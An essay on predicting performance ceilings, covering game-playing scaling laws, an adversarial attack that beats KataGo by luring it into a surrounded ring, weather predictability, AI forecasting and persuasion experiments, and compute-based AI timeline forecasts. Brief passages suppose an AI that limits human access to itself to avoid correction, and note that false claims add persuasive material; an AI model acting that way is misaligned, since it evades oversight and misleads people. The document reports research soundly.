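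Each step up in board size required about seven times as much computation to reach perfect play, so going from 6×6 to 9×9 took about 7³, or 343, times as much. Jones fitted one formula to all the boards and could also predict results on the larger boards from the smaller ones. The predictions improved as he included more board sizes.

In Jones's formula, the 9×9 line rises and then flattens abruptly, so the rising part alone would not have revealed the ceiling. He could predict the ceiling on a large board because models trained with less compute had already reached it on small ones. To repeat this elsewhere, a forecaster needs a family of similar tasks, including some that today's systems can do perfectly.

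Jones also found that more training could replace search during play. A model with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength, until the search could be reduced no further.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. They pointed out that if Elo rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in computation, playing strength follows a power law. At 500 points per tenfold increase, strength grows as C^1.25, where C is computation. They also worked out which network size gives the strongest player for a given amount of computation.

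Their follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), looks for the cause of these laws. A few positions occur in a great many matches and most occur very rarely, much as a few words make up most of a text. The models learned the common positions first. However, larger models played worse in some games where positions near the end were unusually common. They seemed to improve at those positions while getting worse at the opening positions, which mattered more. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this decline.

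### Odds that skill cannot overcome

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each game without one of its knights. On equal terms he would have been lucky to draw once. He won 5–1, so the extra knight more than made up for a rating gap of roughly 900 points.

How large a disadvantage skill can overcome depends on the opponent. Enthusiasts have trained versions of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero for odds games, in which one side starts with a handicap. One version starts without its queen and still wins most of its games against people, including some who easily beat Stockfish with the same handicap. Yet Stockfish is the better player in a normal game. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, which helps little when it is a queen down. The Leela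 version steers toward complicated positions in which people tend to make mistakes.

Without a queen, neither would have any chance against a strong engine. When a position contains no forced win, even the best player can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. This is also a reason to doubt that Smerdon's result is a permanent limit. Komodo was not built for odds games, and a version of Leela built for them has since beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

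### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Yet their program was so weak at Go in general that ordinary amateurs could beat it.

The attacking program's main trick was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. A follow-up study in 2024 tested several defences, including training on such attacks. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of the defences.

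Elo ratings rank players in a single order, so they can't represent a cycle in which the amateur beats the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. A rating also summarises results against the usual opponents, who had never tried to build this trap. The losses show that KataGo is further from perfect play than a lead of two or three stones over professionals might suggest, because a perfect player would have no such weakness.

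Regan had allowed for something similar in chess when he required Stockfish to vary its moves. A player who knows exactly how an engine will respond can look for a game in which it makes a mistake and then keep repeating that game.

### What carries over to open-ended work

People studied chess and Go for centuries, the best players worked at them full time, and they learned the result of every game. The best chess players were still about a thousand rating points below what an engine could do. Few other professions offer such good practice, so long experience in them is poor evidence that experts are near a ceiling, though they sometimes are, as the best checkers players were. Without a solution to the game, the best available clue was how often top players drew, and in chess that would have suggested that humans were much closer to perfect play than they were.

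Jones's method could be useful wherever tasks come in graded sizes. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar pattern in AI more generally, with fast gains from computation followed by an eventual plateau, though they trust the fitted laws only over a limited range. Outside games, it is difficult to find an equivalent of the small Hex board, where perfect play is known. Nobody knows what a perfect small company or a perfect short diplomatic negotiation would look like, so a plateau there could reflect either perfection or the limits of the training method.

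Games also give AI a perfect simulator, an advantage it often lacks elsewhere. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules fit in a short program and a simulated game is as good as a real one. There is no such simulator for a war or a new drug, so progress in those fields could be much slower than in Go even if the ceiling is just as high.

The ceiling may matter less outside games. A chess player who starts without a queen cannot buy another, but an AI that starts without money can earn some or find allies. Many real contests resemble Go more than chess because a slight advantage can decide who wins everything. A trading firm whose prices are a little more accurate than its rivals' can take most of the profit, even if nobody could improve on those prices by much.

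The weaknesses of Go programs are the hardest part of the evidence from games to apply to more general AI. People might defeat a generally superior AI by finding a flaw that its usual performance does not reveal. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's flaw by training against a fixed copy that they could play as often as they liked. People may not get that many attempts against an AI that controls who has access to it, or one that learns from its first defeat.

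## Weather, political forecasting and persuasion as tests of predicted ceilings

Perfect performance is usually impossible to define outside games, but researchers have sometimes predicted a ceiling in advance. They have done so for weather forecasting since the 1960s, based on the physics of fluids. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting or persuasion. There is now some evidence about the predictions in all three fields.

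### Why meteorologists expect a limit of about two weeks

The idea that turbulent fluids have a fixed prediction horizon, however good the measurements, goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that two states of the atmosphere that differ by a tiny observational error would, within a finite time, differ as much as two states picked at random.

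Lorenz tested the idea on a simplified model that tracks the error in motions of each size. A forecaster who misses a small swirl soon gets the surrounding cloud wrong, and later the storm that contains it. In the model, forecasts of cumulus clouds fail after about an hour, forecasts of ordinary weather systems after a few days, and forecasts of the largest patterns after a few weeks. These limits disappear if energy falls off too steeply from large motions to small ones, because better measurements can then keep extending the forecast.

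Palmer illustrates the argument with a computer model that predicts storms seven days ahead. Because errors in smaller motions grow faster, making the model's grid twice as fine might add only 3.5 days. Doubling it again would add 1.75 days, and the total would never exceed 14 days, however fine the grid. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid flow have such a limit.

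*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

Later estimates are mostly a little higher. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the practical limit for day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about ten days. In their experiments, cutting the uncertainty in the starting conditions to a tenth extended this limit by up to five days, but by much less for small events such as thunderstorms. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods, and Zhang's co-authors defended them in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020).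 Other teams have used a detailed model to forecast a slightly altered copy of itself, and found limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

### A thirty-day forecast made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned from records of global weather between 1979 and 2015. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, and feeding each prediction back into the model produces a longer forecast. For each date they tested, Vonich and Hakim did the following:

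1. They started GraphCast from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere on that date and let it run.
2. They compared the forecast with what the weather actually did.
3. They calculated how to change each number in the starting conditions to reduce the error, made a small change and ran the forecast again.
4. They repeated this many times while extending the comparison from 2 days to 14, and to 32 days for a smaller set of dates.

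Across 732 starting times in 2020, the new starting conditions cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Meteorologists often measure how long a forecast stays useful with the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted and actual departures from the normal weather for the time of year. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters usually call a forecast useful if it scores at least 0.6. The 61 forecasts tuned over 32 days stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days on average. Some skill was still statistically detectable after 33 days.

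Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the search for the starting conditions used the weather the forecasts were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim claim only that there are starting conditions that lead to skilful forecasts beyond two weeks, and leave open whether anyone could find them in real time.

Even the narrower claim is hard to establish. If someone films a pinball's path and then tries slightly different launches in a simulator until one matches the film, that launch may be closer to the real one than the original measurement was. But if the simulator has faults, the launch may match only because it compensates for them.

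Some of the evidence favours a real correction. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the usual errors in reconstructions of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened a large tropical circulation which, according to independent balloon measurements, the reconstruction underestimates. But when Vonich and Hakim used the same starting conditions in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to GraphCast, though Pangu-Weather could not use all the information in the new starting conditions.

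In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the later weather as a guide. Over ten days this cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting conditions and 80% from adjusting both. A better match with later weather therefore does not show whether the error came from the starting conditions or the model. Adjusting the model separately for each day cut the error by 87%, but Vonich and Hakim warn that some of this reduction may come from fitting GraphCast to one stretch of weather. They write that the follow-up "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer limit.

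They also tried accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. The altered starting conditions then cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. The 31% and 21% figures are probably a better guide to how much of the correction is real, although the two models may share some faults.

Palmer gives another reason for caution, a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the usual starting error by a factor of 1,000 and tracked its growth. Small-scale errors grew very fast in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument requires, but not in Pangu-Weather. An AI model might therefore stay accurate for a month because it lacks the fast error growth that limits forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real weather, not another run of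 the same model, so small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather patterns. This answer is convincing only if the match did not come from fitting, which their follow-up leaves uncertain.

The forecasts tuned over 14 days beat ordinary forecasts until about day 30, although they used no information about the weather after day 14. This does not show that the weather on day 30 was predictable from day 0, because tuning had already brought the forecasts close to the true weather on day 14, and a forecast that is nearly right on one day will usually be good for some days afterwards.

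### What AI has added to real forecasts

Forecasts issued in real time do not have this problem. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) started issuing a single AI forecast in February 2025 (ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*). In July it added an AI ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. For most variables, the AI forecasts have errors 5 to 15% lower than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts up to 15 days ahead (ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*). For rain and snow, they give up to one extra day of warning.

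ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the physics-based ensemble still predicts wind speed near the ground better than the AI ensemble does. In an ECMWF presentation, Haiden (2026) shows that outside the tropics the AI ensemble typically makes 10 to 20% fewer large errors in five-day forecasts of winter temperature, but is not always better over Europe.

*SD3* (2026) claims that a system combining physics and AI leads the world, with an anomaly correlation above 0.6 on day ten for air pressure patterns over the Northern Hemisphere. GraphCast stayed above the same threshold for 27.5 days when Vonich and Hakim chose its starting conditions in hindsight. The estimates below use somewhat different measures, but none of the longer ones describes a forecast that anyone can issue today.

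| Type of forecast | Approximate limit | Available in real time? |
|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day weather outside the tropics, 2019 | 10 days | Yes |
| The same, with a tenth of the uncertainty at the start | Up to 15 days | Only with far better starting conditions |
| A detailed model forecasting an altered copy of itself, outside the tropics | 17 days | No |
| GraphCast, with starting conditions chosen in hindsight | 27.5 days | No |

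Most AI weather models also have trouble with longer forecasts. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable, drifted away from realistic weather or lost the seasons. These are failures of the models, so they provide little evidence about how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.

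A forecaster can also choose an easier target. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *S2S-JEPA* that AI models deteriorate after two weeks largely because developers train them to predict fine details that nobody can predict that far ahead. Their model predicts only slow changes. It is about as good as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. This is consistent with Lorenz's work, because he gave a separate limit for each scale of motion.

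So far, AI has brought weather forecasts closer to the predicted ceiling without passing it. If the limit for day-to-day weather is about 15 days, today's ten-day forecasts could be extended by roughly five days. Gaining most of those days would require much better knowledge of the atmosphere's current state, which even a superintelligence could get only from new measurements or a much better way of combining the existing ones.

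### A prediction about predicting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a ceiling in political forecasting is less precise. They had no equivalent of Lorenz's model and did not estimate the irreducible error. They also set no deadline for their prediction and did not specify how large a lead over trained human teams would count as meaningful.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with people on questions about future events, whose answers the models cannot have seen in training. By the first half of 2026, the best models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters. If the trend continued linearly, AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. Scott Alexander, however, judged that the best forecasting AIs already roughly equalled the top humans. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time.

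These results show that AI forecasting has improved a lot, but they do not yet refute the prediction. A model that matches superforecasters has not meaningfully outperformed them, and the Metaculus Cup is only one tournament. Beating individuals is also easier than beating a team, because averaging a team's forecasts often removes some of the error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and two forecasters say 60% and 80%, each is ten points off, but their average is exactly right. People's errors do not always cancel out this completely.

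In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that irreducible error is not "a specific number that is fixed for all time", and that AI may help researchers find better ways to train human forecasters. An AI could therefore far surpass the superforecasters of 2025 without refuting the prediction, if people improved too.

### Why winning a tournament does not locate the ceiling

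Forecasters call the squared error of a probability forecast its Brier score. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, or floor, and the second is the forecaster's own error, which disappears when q equals p. The floor is 0.21 for an event with a true probability of 0.7, as in the election example, 0.25 for a coin toss, and 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance. A tournament with many near-certain questions will therefore produce excellent scores, so comparing scores from different tournaments requires adjusting for difficulty.

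Nobody knows the true probabilities of political events, so nobody can calculate the floor for a real tournament. Without it, the final standings don't show how close the winner came to the best possible score. Suppose an AI wins with an average score of 0.12 and the best human team scores 0.13. If the floor is 0.11, the AI has closed half of the gap between the team and the floor. If the floor is 0.03, it has closed only a tenth.

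Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate on average doesn't reveal the floor either. Someone who says 50% for every question will look well calibrated if half the events happen. Her average score will be 0.25, even if a better-informed forecaster could have predicted every event correctly.

Luck also has a large effect on who wins. Suppose every question has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 per question. In a tournament with 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster gets the better total score about 22% of the time. The expected advantage becomes twice as large as the typical random variation after roughly 340 questions. With one national election every four years, a country would need more than 1,300 years to provide that many. Elections alone therefore can't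 test the prediction quickly, and tournaments have to include many other kinds of events.

A series of tournaments would be more informative. If AI matched the best human teams and then stopped improving for years, despite better models and more information, this would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that humans were already near the limit. If AI's error scores kept falling on questions of the same difficulty, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about where the limit is. The lowest possible score is no higher than any score an AI can reliably achieve, but these results wouldn't show how much lower it is.

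### AI against expert persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the policy again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

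The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|
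| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI (six models) | – | About 12.9 points |

The AI models changed opinions about 55% more than the elite debaters did before coaching. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

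The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. They remained 4.1 points behind the AI models in the same experiment.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its effect was almost identical to that of the coached debaters. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in the time available.

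The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers' company had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

### Did the experiments test the prediction?

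Hackenburg and colleagues did not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Changing one's mind about a government policy is not acting against one's own interest. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity costs a little, but many people are glad to do it. A direct test would involve persuading people to do something they would regret, such as sending their savings to a fraudster, and researchers can't ethically run that experiment with real losses.

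The results do count against the broader idea that skilled humans are close to the ceiling on persuasion. At least in short text conversations, even world-class debaters left a lot of room for improvement. It would be surprising if the AI's advantage disappeared completely when the persuader wanted something harmful, although people may be more suspicious when they have more to lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that people in the experiments lacked simple tools. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. Since speed and volume explain most of the AI's advantage, a team of debaters who could paste in prepared arguments might close much of the gap, though nobody has tested this.

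Persuading people in an experiment is also easier than influencing a country. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened. That is weak evidence about how persuasive AI can be, because a persuader first has to get people's attention, and few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger unless they are paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

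### Diminishing returns to saying more

The AI made many factual claims when persuading people, and extra claims seem to have diminishing returns. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation and changed opinions by roughly 10 points, while the unrestricted AI made about 37 and changed them by about 4 points more. That is around 0.8 points per claim for the first 12 and less than 0.2 for each of the next 25. The comparison is rough because the two versions also differed in speed.

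Across all the groups of persuaders, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount, which is about 2.6 points when estimated from the two AI versions. If the pattern continued, another two doublings would bring the total to 148 claims and add about 5 points. But in a 14-minute conversation, the persuader would have to make a new claim about every six seconds, and few people could follow that. The ceiling may therefore depend more on how fast people read than on how intelligent the persuader is.

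The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A persuader that uses false claims as well as true ones therefore has more material, which could raise the ceiling on persuasion in the short term.

Factual detail also seems to influence persuasiveness more than model size or tailoring the message to the individual, according to experiments by Hackenburg and others reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The evidence on tailoring is mixed, since another team found that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

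Most of the effect also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

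A lasting effect of 1.9 points could still decide a close election if it applied to enough voters. An AI could also repeat the conversation many times at little cost, but nobody knows whether the effects would add up or people would stop listening.

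## Methods that combine limits with extrapolation

Weather forecasters have both a rough limit from theory and decades of scores that show how fast real forecasts are approaching it. AI has no equivalent of Lorenz's model, so AI forecasters have had to take their limits mostly from the human brain and the physics of computers. To combine a limit with a trend, they also need to express the limit as a number. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits against explosive economic growth rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

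### Growth curves with a ceiling from theory

Technological forecasters often fit a logistic curve to past performance. The curve has three unknowns: the ceiling, the growth rate and the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Early data say very little about the ceiling, but if theory supplies it, the data only have to settle the other two. Let f be performance as a fraction of the ceiling. A logistic curve then becomes a straight line in time t,

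ln(f / (1 − f)) = a + bt

and two good measurements are enough to find a and b.

Solar cells show how this works. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum share of the energy in sunlight that a cell made from a single material could turn into electricity. Later refinements put the limit for silicon at about 29.4%. The first practical silicon cell, in 1954, converted about 6%, and the best one in 1999 about 25%. The logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 29.4% predicts 28.6% for 2025, while a straight line predicts 36%. The record in 2025 was just under 28%.

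This example benefits from hindsight, and by 1999 silicon cells had already reached most of their theoretical maximum efficiency. The method would also have failed for a forecaster who applied silicon's limit to all solar cells, because cells that stack a second material on top of the silicon have passed 34% efficiency.

Estimating the ceiling from the data is riskier. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States and got a ceiling of 197 million. Their curve was still within 2% of the actual population in 1950, but the population passed 197 million before 1970. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis later fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data. They found that even with half the curve visible and errors below 10% on each point, the estimated ceiling could still be off by up to 20%, at 90% confidence.

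Some ceilings hold by definition. J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry used the method in 1971 to study how new products replace old ones, where market share can't exceed 100%. AI benchmark scores have the same kind of ceiling, but each ceiling applies only to its own test. For AI capability in general, nobody has a ceiling as well founded as silicon's.

### Biological anchors

The human brain proves that some finite amount of computation is enough for human intelligence. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used this to forecast "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it.

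Her estimates of the computation start from different facts about biology:

- **A human lifetime.** A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ in total.
- **Evolution.** About 10²¹ animals, most of them as simple as tiny worms, each performed about 10⁴ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. That makes 10⁴¹.
- **A brain-sized neural network.** Developers train a network roughly as powerful as the brain with the methods of 2020. The central estimates run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸.
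- **The genome.** This variant assumes that the network needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted it, because it implied that researchers could already have trained a system to pick up new video games quickly for about $2 million, and nobody had.

For the neural network, which she considered the most plausible starting point, she used the formula

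training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶. KP^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters P. H is the "horizon", the length of experience needed to tell whether the model did well. With 10¹⁴ examples, a ten-second horizon gives 10³¹ operations and a one-year horizon gives about 3 × 10³⁷. Cotra considered anything from a second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

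These anchors are only soft bounds on the requirement. Human intelligence evolved with about 10⁴¹ operations in animal brains, but that figure excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, and evolution may have been lucky. The lifetime figure is an even weaker bound, because babies may inherit useful expectations about faces, language and objects that an AI would have to learn. Cotra therefore put the central estimate for that anchor a thousand times higher, at about 10²⁷.

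She then projected growth in spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency until they met the requirement. This gave a median date in the early 2050s.

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured rate was closer to 200%. Her estimate came mainly from a single study of image recognition, and she said she had spent the least time on this part. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like the one in that study. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

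That error is enough to explain most of the miss. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵, effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. That takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that putting the measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model moves its predicted date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

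The strange anchors hardly affected the result, although they attracted most of the early criticism. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the complicated model depended on one or two rough guesses, mainly about Moore's law (the long-run fall in the price of computation) but also about algorithmic progress.

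The trend-based half of Cotra's method failed on one important input. Much less of the half based on biology has been tested. The raw lifetime anchor was too low, since developers had trained models with about 10²⁵ operations by early 2023 without producing transformative AI, but the higher anchors remain untested.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method. He accepts that Cotra treats computation as the only obstacle and that developers probably won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training she describes. But he thinks it would be at least mildly surprising if they still hadn't built it once they could afford the largest training runs anyone has reason to think necessary. Cotra projects that they will be able to afford those runs by about 2060, and Karnofsky put the chance of transformative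 AI by then at 50%.

At the measured growth rate, the date comes much sooner. Effective compute would pass even the evolution anchor in about 2037, although it is doubtful that spending can keep growing that quickly until then. If transformative AI had still not arrived by then, the obstacle would probably be something other than compute, such as a lack of suitable training data.

### The Direct Approach

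Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to get a bound from language models instead of animals. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from human ones, they reason, the model must be at least as competent at writing papers as the people it imitates. The reverse isn't true, since a Go program can be far better than any human and still be easy to recognise as a machine. Training a perfect imitator is therefore one way to reach human-level performance, but other ways may need less compute, so the compute it takes is an upper bound on the amount required.

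Their method, which they call the Direct Approach, turns this into a number in five steps.

1. A scaling law splits a language model's loss L into the irreducible part E and an excess, d = L − E. If E really is the unpredictability of human text, then d measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. A judge reads a text one token at a time and asks whether a human or the model wrote it. An ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, multiplies the odds after each token by the ratio of the two. If a human wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds moves towards "human" by d per token on average.
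3. The judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence either way. That means odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 2.2. The judge will be right nine times out of ten, so the average movement in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76. On average this takes 1.76/d tokens.
4. Real judges miss most of the evidence. If they learn s times more slowly than the ideal judge, they need

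k = 1.76 × s / d

tokens. 

5. The scaling law gives the smallest d that a developer can reach with a given amount of computation. Choosing the k that a job requires therefore fixes how much computation is enough.

Chinchilla, which took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, has an excess loss of 0.25 under the original scaling law. An ideal judge would recognise its writing after about seven tokens, and a judge 50 times slower would do so after about 350. To go unrecognised by the slower judge for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, a model must reduce its excess loss to 0.0088, which takes about 10³³ operations.

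The link between loss and detectability comes from theory, and the scaling law comes from data. The result depends heavily on both. Doubling the length of text that passes takes about 90 times as much computation, so modest disagreements about s or k change the estimate enormously. Barnett and Besiroglu's central range for s, which is based on guesses by colleagues at Epoch AI, runs from about 10 to 290. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the estimate by a factor of more than a billion.

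The result also depends on the floor E. With the revised values that Besiroglu later helped to estimate, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10³⁰ operations, roughly 1/200 of the original figure. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from 10²⁵ operations in early 2023, it reaches the revised figure in late 2028 and the original in early 2031.

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), published on Nuño Sempere's website, describes the paper's output as a forecast of an upper bound on the computation needed, conditional on the scaling laws continuing. Epoch AI also built an online model that combines the bound with trends in algorithms, investment and the cost of computation to estimate a date, but warned that the output did not represent the authors' overall view.

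The step from imitation to competence is the hardest to check. A judge who looks at style might miss the one wrong line that invalidates a proof. The necessary length is also a guess, since 10,000 tokens may be enough to write a paper but not to do the months of research behind it. Because the target is human performance, the bound can't be used to estimate how far AI could surpass humans.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments that would narrow the uncertainty. Volunteers could read text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, which would give an estimate of s. Researchers could also apply the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go and compare its bounds with the computation that programs needed. They acknowledged in their 2023 paper that nobody had tested the method empirically.

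### How far away is the limit?

Other forecasters start with today's AI and estimate how much its inputs could improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), labeled a rough research note, gives this estimate in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement | How Forethought gets the figure |
|---|---|---|
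| Software | About 12 orders of magnitude | 5 to match the efficiency of human learning, plus 4 to 10 for improving on it |
| Chip technology | About 2 with today's kind of chip, about 6 in total | Existing estimates for silicon, then the Landauer limit at 10 bit erasures per operation |
| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, about 14 with all the Sun's energy | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold and solar power on Earth 3,000-fold; space adds a factor of a billion |

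The three add up to about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. These totals don't include the effects of laws, costs and human decisions, any of which could stop progress much earlier.

Physics supports the chip figures well, but it gives much less support to the software figure, which is more than half of the total on Earth. Forethought assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations. A human learns with about 10²⁴, which accounts for the first five orders of magnitude. The other four to ten come from estimating how much better than a human a learner could be. For example, people spend little of their lives in focused study, and the human brain had to evolve to fit inside a skull.

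The first five depend on the same comparison as Cotra's lifetime anchor and have the same weakness. If babies start with knowledge that took evolution far more than 10²⁴ operations to find, a machine that starts from nothing may never learn as efficiently as they do. But developers can start from what earlier models have learned.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They accept that software must have some limit, if only because a finite computer can run only a finite number of different programs. But they see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the first systems that can automate the research. Like Bostrom, they presume that humans were just the first animals clever enough to do science. Human abilities vary widely,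 and humanity keeps gaining from larger populations and more specialisation. The first AI systems that can automate the research will also probably have used far more computation in training than a person uses while growing up, which suggests that their training could become much more efficient.

Of these arguments, only the comparison with human learning suggests how far away the limit might be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses this comparison to estimate that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of software progress would remain after full automation. Davidson and Houlden admit that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

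Davidson and Houlden then add this limit to a model of growth in which a parameter r measures the returns to research. When r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last, because better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Their median estimate for r at the start is 1.2, based partly on how much extra research past improvements required. They subtract a constant from r at every doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit.

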